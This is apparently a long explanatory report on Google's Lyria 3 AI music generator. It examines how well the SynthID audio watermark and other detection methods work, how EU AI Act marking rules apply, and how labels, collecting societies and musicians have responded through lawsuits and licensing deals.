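Google uses deep learning for SynthID but hasn't explained how its audio detector works. An older method, spread-spectrum watermarking, illustrates the general idea. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content*, a study for the European Commission by Serra, Araz and colleagues (2026), describes the older method as mature enough for commercial use.

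Suppose the software divides a spectrogram into cells and a secret pattern gives each cell a value of +1 or −1. To mark the song, the software makes the +1 cells slightly louder and the −1 cells slightly quieter. The detector knows the pattern and calculates

score = (x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + x_N w_N) / N

Here x is how far a cell is above or below its usual level, w is its value in the secret pattern, and N is the number of cells. The positive and negative terms mostly cancel in an unmarked song, so the score is close to zero, while every cell in a marked song raises the score slightly.

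If the cells of ordinary music typically vary by 1 unit and the watermark changes each by 0.1, one cell is not enough to tell whether a song is marked. But over 10,000 independent cells, an unmarked song scores about 0, give or take 0.01, and a marked one about 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.05 would separate them almost perfectly. In a snippet with only 400 cells, chance variation grows to 0.05, and the same cut-off would wrongly flag about 16% of unmarked snippets and miss about 16% of marked ones.

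Changing the speed of a song moves the sound into other cells, so the pattern no longer lines up. Developers of neural watermarks can train their systems on sped-up, noisy and compressed audio so that detection still works. They can also make the mark stronger, but at some point people will hear it.

### What Google has published

Google DeepMind says the audio watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and changes in speed. It doesn't specify how much noise, what quality of MP3 or how large a change in speed. By comparison, *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026), a paper on a different watermark, lists tests such as playing audio 1.1 times faster, compressing it to a 64 kbps MP3 and cutting it to half its length. Other researchers can repeat tests described in that much detail.

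ElevenLabs tested SynthID before adopting it. In *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, Fletcher reports a high detection rate and few false positives, and says the mark survives trimming and conversion to another file type. The company gives no figures for these results.

Google has published a paper on its image watermark, *SynthID-Image* (2025), and released its text watermark as open source, but it doesn't appear to have published a comparable paper or code for audio. In Google's own tests, one version of the image watermark detected 99.72% of marked images under worst-case alterations, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. The next best method detected 83.37%. These results are strong, but they don't show how well the watermark works on music, because images and sound go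 through different kinds of editing.

### Checking a song in Gemini

To check a song, a user signs in to the Gemini app, uploads the file and asks whether Google AI created or edited it. The file can be up to 100 MB and must be shorter than an hour, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. Each user can run about ten audio checks in any 24-hour period, up to a total of three hours of audio.

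Gemini's answer can combine a watermark scan with a language model's interpretation. When Google introduced the same check for video, it wrote that Gemini scans for SynthID and uses "its own reasoning" to respond. The scan detects the mark itself, and Gemini can report which seconds of the audio contain it. If the answer is that Gemini found no watermark but the singer sounds artificial, the second part is a guess, and Google hasn't published how often such guesses are right.

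People who want only the watermark result can use the SynthID Detector website. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced its general release on 7 October. The site accepts six audio formats, including MP3 and WAV, and shows which segments carry the mark. It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Gemini recognises only Google's own.

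#### When the mark is there

A positive result in Gemini means Google's AI made or edited at least part of the file. A band that sang and played everything except a drum loop from Lyria could get a positive result for its song. The segment report might not help much if the loop ran through the whole song.

A positive result also doesn't identify Lyria as the source. Google had watermarked 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to its *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*. The 150 million songs that Lyria 3 had generated by late April would total only about 143 years at 30 seconds each, or 856 years at three minutes each. Nearly all the marked audio must therefore have come from elsewhere, presumably from tools that generate speech and video. If a file is plainly a song, Lyria is still the most likely source.

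According to its FAQ, the Detector in very rare cases reports a watermark in content that never had one. Somebody might also try to forge the mark to make a human recording look AI-made. Fletcher says nobody can copy ElevenLabs' version onto audio that the company didn't generate. Serra and colleagues point out that research on audio watermarks usually tests whether a mark can be removed and leaves out forgery, so there is little independent evidence on whether marks can be forged.

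#### When the mark is missing

Google's help page overstates what a negative result means. It says that if Gemini finds no mark in an image or video, Google's AI didn't create or edit it. But the same page also says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. The Detector's FAQ says more cautiously that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI.

Most AI songs on the internet would probably produce a negative result anyway, because Suno isn't among the companies Google names as SynthID partners. ElevenLabs is a partner and embeds SynthID in its audio, but Google's tools can't yet detect it, according to ElevenLabs' *How can I check whether a piece of audio was generated*. Users have to try ElevenLabs' own detector.

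### A million uploads

Even a good detector can mislead when it checks enough songs. The rates in this example are invented, because Google hasn't published real ones.

Suppose a streaming service receives a million songs. People made 600,000 of them, generators without SynthID made 380,000, and Lyria made 20,000. Suppose also that the detector finds the mark in 95% of the Lyria songs and wrongly reports it in 0.1% of the others.

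| Who or what made the songs | Number of songs | Mark reported | No mark reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 600,000 | 600 | 599,400 |
| Other generators | 380,000 | 380 | 379,620 |
| Lyria | 20,000 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,980 | 980,020 |

About 95% of the positive results are correct, but the detector has flagged 600 songs by people. The negative results are much less informative. Of the 980,020 songs in which the detector reported no mark, 380,620 came from AI, so a service that labelled them all "human-made" would be wrong about 39% of the time.

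The value of a positive result depends on how common Lyria songs are:

share of positives that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

In this formula, p is the share of uploads from Lyria, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. If Lyria had made only 1,000 of the million songs, the detector would find 950 of them and wrongly flag 999 others, so fewer than half of its positives would be correct. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, it would wrongly flag only about ten. Either rate could count as "very rare", so the missing figure is needed to judge how far a positive result can be trusted.

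### Independent research on audio watermarks

Nobody appears to have published a large independent test of SynthID on music. People can run small tests with the public Detector, but its terms ban bulk checks by software. Research on other audio watermarks gives some idea of how SynthID might perform.

*SoK* (2025) surveyed 22 audio watermarks and reproduced nine of them, using three test sets that covered speech and music. It describes this work as the first large-scale measurement of its kind. Serra and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed more than a dozen specialists, and looked closely at two systems: AudioSeal, a neural watermark from Meta, and Audiowmark, which uses conventional signal processing. Both were close to 100% accurate on unaltered audio, but Serra and colleagues warn that this isn't a realistic test because most audio is compressed before it reaches listeners.

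Audiowmark stores a 128-bit message. In a 2023 test by the developers of WavMark, a competing neural system, about 3% of the bits (roughly four) were wrong before any changes to the audio, and about 14% (18) were wrong after common modifications. WavMark got about 0.5% wrong under similar conditions. A message with 18 errors may be unreadable, but random guessing would get about 64 bits wrong, so a detector could still tell that a mark was present. SynthID may therefore tolerate more damage if it only has to detect a mark, not read a message.

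Serra and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Wen and others that every available audio watermark was vulnerable when a loudspeaker played the sound and a microphone recorded it again. Echoes, background noise and the equipment distort the mark. A phone video of a party where a Lyria song is playing could therefore test negative for the watermark even though the song is easy to recognise.

Neural codecs, a newer kind of compression software, are another problem. They work much like the autoencoder in a latent diffusion model and aren't designed to preserve a pattern that nobody can hear. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) write in *CRAW* that existing watermarks added after generation fail under neural codecs and noise-reduction software, both routinely used to store, send and process audio. Their own watermarking system, designed for speech, was more robust than earlier ones in their tests.

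Other researchers have tried placing the mark in the compressed representation, so that a codec is more likely to keep it. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) does this with a small, fixed change to the latents of an existing codec. In *MusicMark*, Yun, Yun and colleagues (2026) instead add the watermark while a model is generating the music. They argue that most earlier work was on speech and that its methods transfer poorly to music, which has a more complex structure and texture.

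Yun and colleagues also object that a user can skip a watermark added as a separate final step. This is a serious weakness in a model that people download and run themselves, but it matters less for Lyria 3 because Google runs the model on its own servers and delivers only the marked song.

Some people also remove watermarks on purpose. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) reports that internet users have built tools that they claim remove SynthID.

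### Signed metadata

A generator can also attach a signed statement about where a file came from. The best-known standard is C2PA, whose labels are called Content Credentials. The company that made the file calculates a short code from its contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and changing even one note of the song makes the check fail.

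Signed metadata leaves the sound untouched and can hold far more information than a watermark. AudioSeal's message is 32 bits long, while a C2PA record can exceed a megabyte and include the prompt, the model and a list of edits. But a signature only proves who signed the record, so the record's value depends on whether the signer is honest.

The main weakness is that metadata is easy to lose. Serra and colleagues explain that ordinary compression or conversion to another format breaks the link between the signature and the sound. If a website strips out the record, nobody can tell from the file that it ever had one.

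Gemini can read Content Credentials as well as SynthID. Google says it uses Content Credentials in a growing number of its generative tools, though it doesn't mention Lyria in that announcement. The two methods could work well together. For example, Fletcher raises the possibility of using SynthID to reattach credentials that a file has lost.

### Classifiers and Deezer's counts

A classifier checks for traces that generation leaves in the sound, often from the decoder that turns latents into audio, so it doesn't need help from the company that made the generator. Researchers can train one by passing real songs through the decoders of known AI systems and teaching it to tell each original from its copy. Since both versions contain the same music, the classifier can't rely on genre or recording quality.

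Classifiers were more than 99% accurate in the laboratory, according to Serra and colleagues, but did much worse outside it. After some common edits, accuracy fell below 20% or almost to zero, and classifiers trained on one family of decoders often failed on another. A classifier that worked on one version of Lyria could therefore fail on a new one, even if Google wasn't trying to hide anything.

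| | SynthID | Signed metadata | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the generator's developer have to take part? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What happens after conversion to MP3? | Google says the mark survives | The signature usually breaks | Accuracy may fall |
| What does a positive result mean? | A participating company's AI made or edited some of the audio | The signer declared that AI was involved | The sound resembles the output of known AI systems |

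Deezer, a French music streaming service, has used its own classifier to detect AI-generated music since early 2025. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the company detected over 42 million such tracks and excluded them from its recommendations.

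These tracks account for 1–3% of streams on Deezer. The company found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone had manipulated the play counts. Deezer doesn't pay royalties for streams it identifies as fraudulent.

The counts depend on the classifier, so they leave out any AI songs it misses and include any human songs it flags by mistake. Wendel gives no error rates. If Deezer receives another 90,000 tracks a day from people, then at a hypothetical false-positive rate of 0.1% it would wrongly keep about 90 of them a day out of recommendations. Deezer also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large and its detector looking accurate.

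It isn't clear how well Deezer detects Lyria. The company names Suno, Udio and Riffusion as examples of generators it can recognise. Riffusion, now Google's Flow Music, originally used a different model from Lyria. Deezer says it could add almost any generator with enough examples, and that its system is getting better at recognising unfamiliar generators.

Songs that are only partly AI-generated are harder to classify. Deezer plans to introduce a filter in December that removes fully AI-generated songs from search results but not AI-assisted tracks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026). SynthID has an advantage, at least for music from Google, because it can reveal a marked passage within a longer recording.

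### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including audio, so that software can read the mark and identify the output as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically possible. Tools that only help with standard editing, such as noise reduction, are exempt.

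The EU AI Act's Article 50 transparency rules took effect in August 2026 (Daws, 2026, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*). Shortly beforehand, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gave providers of systems already on the EU market before 2 August four more months to comply with the marking duty, while newer systems had to comply immediately, according to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026).

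That extension expired on 2 December. Lyria 3 dates from February and Lyria 3.5 first appeared on 29 July, so it may have covered both. That no longer matters much, because Google was already watermarking Lyria's output and the duty now applies to both old and new systems. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

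It is less certain whether SynthID alone is enough. Serra and colleagues conclude that no single technology meets all four requirements and recommend combining watermarks, signed metadata and classifiers. Interoperability looks like SynthID's weakest point, since Google's tools can't read ElevenLabs' marks even though both companies use SynthID. However, the study was independent advice and doesn't determine what regulators will accept.

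Google also signed the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which is meant to help companies apply these rules. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, supported the aim but warned that too many overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people. Google has an interest in lighter regulation, but the concern is reasonable.

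### Do listeners see a label?

A song can comply with Article 50(2) without its listeners learning that it was made with AI. Ball calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", because a detector can read the mark but the person who receives the file sees no sign of it. The criticism is fair, although people who already suspect a song is AI-made can now check it for Google's mark with the public SynthID Detector.

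YouTube is the obvious place to turn SynthID into a visible label, since Google owns both. In May, Google said that YouTube has labels for AI-generated content, but it didn't say that finding SynthID in an uploaded song triggers one. Google also launched a detection service that other companies can use to label AI-generated media, but it named no streaming service among the customers. ElevenLabs says its own watermarks are not connected to other platforms' rules on content or payment.

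Deezer has labelled albums with AI-generated music since June 2025, but it relies on its classifier to identify that music. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 80% of 9,000 respondents in eight countries agreed that services should label both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music.

Many listeners may not know that their collections include AI-generated music. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Deezer separately checked the libraries of more than 53,000 subscribers who joined from other services in October and found at least one such track in nearly 57% of them. The two figures describe different groups, and a single track in a library of thousands is easy to overlook.

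## How did musicians, labels and collecting societies react?

The strongest response to Lyria 3 came from the independent musicians who sued Google in March. No public statement about the model can be found from the three major record companies (Universal, Warner and Sony) or from the collecting societies GEMA, SACEM and PRS for Music. However, Universal, Sony and GEMA have all shown an interest in AI music by suing Suno.

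### Universal's deal with YouTube

Universal's executives discussed AI at length on an earnings call on 5 March, including partnerships with Udio, Stability AI, Klay and Nvidia. Music Business Worldwide's account of the call, *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026), does not mention Lyria.

On 30 October 2025, Universal's chief executive, Lucian Grainge, announced a new licence for Google's YouTube that covers recordings and compositions and includes "guardrails" around AI-generated content. Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, said the guardrails protected its artists' interests "on their platform", according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG has struck a new YouTube deal that includes 'guardrails' around AI* (2025). Neither executive gave the terms.

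Their wording suggests rules about what people can post on YouTube, such as songs in a cloned voice, but doesn't show whether Google DeepMind may train on Universal's catalogue.

Universal's own artists may not have had a say either. In a memo to staff that October, Grainge promised not to license models that use an artist's voice without consent, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge on UMG's AI policy*. Complete Music Update's *Lucian Grainge says artist consent will be sought on AI deals* (2025) points out that the promise covers only voice clones and AI songs that incorporate an artist's existing work. Universal could therefore keep its promise and still license recordings to train a model like Lyria 3, which generates new voices.

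### The settlements with Udio and Suno

The major labels sued both Suno and Udio in 2024. Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025, a day before it announced the YouTube deal, and licensed recordings and compositions for a new Udio subscription service, according to Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* (2025). In return, Udio stopped letting subscribers download their songs. They could no longer put the songs on streaming services or use them in their own content, and many were furious, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Firm Udio Angers Users as Universal Deal Restricts Songs* (2025).

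Warner settled with Suno and Udio in November 2025. Suno then developed its v6 models with Warner, BMG and Believe, and retired its older models. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and on data about which of two versions of a song users preferred, and that it used nothing from Universal or Sony. It also capped monthly downloads, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026).

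Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called the Suno deal the start of a growing source of income for artists and songwriters, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Universal has made a similar deal with ElevenLabs, which announced a licence in September 2026 for a platform where fans will remix songs by artists who choose to take part (ElevenLabs, 2026).

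Universal and Sony are still suing Suno. Their first case concerns 560 recordings, and on 18 September they filed a second over 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). At $750 to $150,000 per work, damages in the second case could in theory range from about $45 million to $9 billion, if every recording qualifies and counts separately. The labels also argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

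Suno has asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first. Motions that could decide the first case are due by 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

| | Udio | Suno | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled and licensed | Two lawsuits pending | YouTube deal with unpublished AI terms |
| Warner | Settled and licensed | Settled and licensed | No public statement on Lyria 3 |
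| Sony | Unsettled as of June 2026 | Two lawsuits pending | No public statement on Lyria 3 |

Anyone can download a Lyria song from the Gemini app. Suno limits downloads, and Udio's deal with Universal required it to stop letting users take songs out of its app.

### Why haven't the labels sued Google?

No major label appears to have sued Google over Lyria by early December 2026, and none has publicly explained why. The labels have business ties with Google. Universal was a partner in YouTube's Music AI Incubator in 2023, and both Universal and Warner took part in the original Dream Track, according to Complete Music Update. YouTube also pays the labels for music. In *The right side of history*, YouTube's head of music calls Grainge "a key partner" and quotes Grainge's congratulations on a payout milestone.

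We can only guess at the labels' reasons. They may have confidentially licensed their music for training. Complete Music Update presumes that their negotiated contracts give Google narrower rights than YouTube's standard terms do. If so, Google would have a weaker defence against Universal than against a musician who accepted the standard terms, and the law alone wouldn't explain why Universal hasn't sued.

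A label also risks more by suing a company that distributes and pays for its music than by suing a start-up. The documented business ties fit this explanation, but they don't prove a motive.

Suno is also an easier legal target. It admitted in court that it used a downloading tool to get audio from YouTube, and Universal and Sony now accuse it of bypassing YouTube's protections. Google owns YouTube and has made no comparable admission about Lyria.

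Finally, the labels may be waiting for a fair use ruling on Suno. A ruling against Suno would strengthen a case against Google, while a ruling for Suno could save the labels the expense of bringing one. US law generally allows three years to sue for copyright infringement, so they can probably wait for at least the first court's decision.

### Musicians outside the negotiations

Independent musicians fear competition from a company they rely on to reach listeners. Ross Kimbarovsky, a lawyer for the musicians suing Google, said Google owns the platform where they distribute their music and runs the system that identifies the music's owners, then used both to train a competing product. Kimbarovsky added that Google knows how licensing works because it licenses music every day for adverts and films. The remarks appear in Music In Africa's *Independent musicians sue Google over alleged AI music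 copyright violations*.

Kimbarovsky was arguing a client's case, but these musicians depend on YouTube whether or not Google copied their songs. A singer who leaves in protest loses an audience, and deleting the videos wouldn't remove them from any model Google had already trained on them.

In 2023, YouTube promised to embrace AI responsibly "together with our music partners". Complete Music Update argues that these partners are labels and distributors with negotiated contracts, not artists who upload their own videos. The musicians accuse Google of skipping licences because copying was "faster and cheaper", and complain that it hasn't named any agreement covering the training data.

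Signing with a major label doesn't guarantee musicians a share of the money the label gets from AI companies. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over the proceeds of their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). A licence between Google and a label could lead to a similar dispute.

### What collecting societies want

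GEMA won its case against Suno in July and says in its *FAQ on the AI lawsuit* that it will examine whether to sue other AI companies. In *Two components*, it explains that it wants songwriters to earn money from both the training of a model and the music the model generates. If GEMA applied this to Lyria, Google would owe money for the songs it trained on and for the new songs Gemini users made.

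GESAC (2026), a group of 32 European authors' societies that represents more than 1.2 million creators, made the most detailed demands. In a submission to the European Commission on 24 June, it asked for EU copyright law to cover every AI service available in Europe, wherever the provider trained its model.

GESAC also wants a "rebuttable presumption of use". If an AI company refused to cooperate with rights holders or to give detailed information about its training data, the law would assume that it had used their works. The company could escape liability only by showing that it hadn't.

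This would reverse the burden of proof in the lawsuit against Google, where the musicians have to prove copying but Google has the records. Unlike a songwriter, a company knows what it put into its own dataset, though it might reasonably object that it is hard to prove a negative for millions of songs.

GESAC is also unhappy with the deals that major rights holders have made, which it says are secretive and leave European authors unpaid. In AlphaGalileo's *Threat or opportunity?*, a representative of the societies says AI companies have systematically refused to negotiate, and that no agreements in Europe cover training on authors' works. If this is true of Google, the "partner agreements" Google cites for Lyria 3 don't include training licences from these societies.

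Like the labels, the societies do business with Google. Italy's SIAE recently renewed its agreements with YouTube and Google, according to Creative Industries News.

### Artists who work with Google

Musicians who praise Google's tools mainly cite their speed and the control they offer. Wyclef Jean tried Music AI Sandbox, Google's experimental toolkit for professionals, and said "you're able to move at light speed with your creativity", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google unveils 'Music AI Sandbox' with the help of Wyclef Jean*. Jean later used Lyria while developing the song "Back From Abu Dhabi".

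The songwriter Justin Tranter used Music AI Sandbox to make "Silent Tension" with the singer Blush and the producer Shawn Wasabi. Tranter wanted the track to show a fusion of human and AI work, according to Google's *How songwriter Justin Tranter helped evolve Music AI Sandbox*. Alex Pall of The Chainsmokers called ProducerAI, which he helped develop, "truly crafted around the musician's experience", according to The Verge Today's *Google producerai deal music* (2026).

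Other collaborators include the producer Yung Spielburg, who used Lyria on the score of a Google DeepMind short film, and the DJ François K. Forsgren says that under Google's deal with Believe, a group of artists and producers will meet the Flow Music team every week and can influence what the team builds.

These endorsements are credible accounts of what the tools are like to use, but Google chose most of the artists and published much of the praise. It doesn't say in its announcements whether it paid them. The artists also use AI for parts of their own work, whereas a Gemini user gets a finished song from a sentence. An artist can enjoy working with Lyria and still object to how Google trained it.

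### How much listening has AI music taken?

AI acts have drawn very few streams so far, according to figures from streaming services and labels. On the March call, Nash presented data on the ten acts that Billboard and the data company Luminate identified as the most prominent AI acts of 2025. The most popular ranked 7,049th in the world. Together, the ten had less than 0.015% of the streams of the top 50,000 artists in the United States.

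This method misses anyone who uses AI without admitting it. Nash also gave a broader estimate that AI music makes up less than 0.5% of listening by real people. Deezer's figures give nearly the same result: if AI songs account for at most 3% of streams and 85% of those streams are fraudulent, genuine listening to AI songs makes up at most 0.03 × 0.15, or 0.45%, of all streams. Nash cited Deezer's fraud rate on the call, so the two estimates may not be independent.

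The number of uploads is a poor measure of harm to musicians because most songs find almost no audience, whoever makes them. About 88% of the 253 million tracks on streaming services had fewer than 1,000 plays last year, according to Luminate data in Music Business Worldwide's *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (2026). Lyria 3 generated 150 million songs in its first ten weeks, more than half the size of that catalogue, but they would take little from other musicians if nobody streamed them.

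#### Universal's protection against dilution

Nash said AI songs weren't materially reducing Universal's royalties, partly because its contracts require streaming services to exclude purely AI-generated tracks when calculating its share. Smaller rights holders without such a clause could receive less as a result.

In the earlier example of dilution, a service had $1 million to divide among 100 million plays of human-made music and five million plays of AI songs. Suppose Universal's artists account for 30 million of those plays.

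| | Universal loses | Other musicians lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has a protective clause | About $14,300 | About $33,300 |
| Only Universal has one | Nothing | About $46,700 |

In the second case, Universal still receives 30% of the money, and the remaining $700,000 is split across 75 million plays, including the AI ones. Other rights holders would lose less if the service paid for Universal's protection itself or refused to pay royalties on AI songs. But the example shows how a major label can truthfully report no harm while independent musicians lose money.

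#### Forecasts of lost income

Collecting societies expect much greater damage. According to GEMA, a study by the consultancy Goldmedia for GEMA and SACEM estimated that 27% of music creators' revenue would be at risk by 2028, with a cumulative loss of €2.7 billion for the two societies' members. Goldmedia used market analysis, expert interviews and a survey of more than 15,000 members, according to CISAC's *Sacem and GEMA unveil results of study*. GESAC cites studies from Spain and Denmark that forecast losses of up to 28%, and an international study that forecasts 24%.

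These are predictions, and the first was published well before Lyria 3 launched. Organisations that want new licence fees also have a reason to publicise large losses. In the Goldmedia survey, 71% of creators feared for their income, but that figure measures worry rather than actual losses.

The forecasts and the listening figures can both be right, because songwriters also earn from broadcasts, adverts, films and music played in shops. GESAC says its members already see businesses replacing licensed music with AI tracks to avoid royalties. It doesn't say in the submission how often this happens, and such losses wouldn't appear in streaming data.

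### Do Lyria songs compete with recorded music?

A 30-second song about a sock probably doesn't compete with commercial music, since no record company sells one and the user would otherwise have sent a joke or a greeting card. Universal's survey of 28,000 people in 13 countries also suggests that AI acts won't easily replace human ones. Among the music streamers surveyed, 69% weren't interested in AI artists and 11% were. But the survey supported Universal's case to investors, and people may like making a song about their dog even if they would never follow an AI singer.

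The musicians suing Google argue that even a 30-second track can replace a licensed recording in an advert. Three-minute tracks make competition more likely because they are long enough to release as songs, use in background playlists or run under a whole video. Google advertised Lyria 3 Pro for vlogs, podcasts, tutorials and game soundtracks, whose makers already license music from composers and music libraries. Google hasn't published how many Lyria tracks people use this way. Composers of background music are the most exposed, because their customers often need only something cheap that fits the mood.
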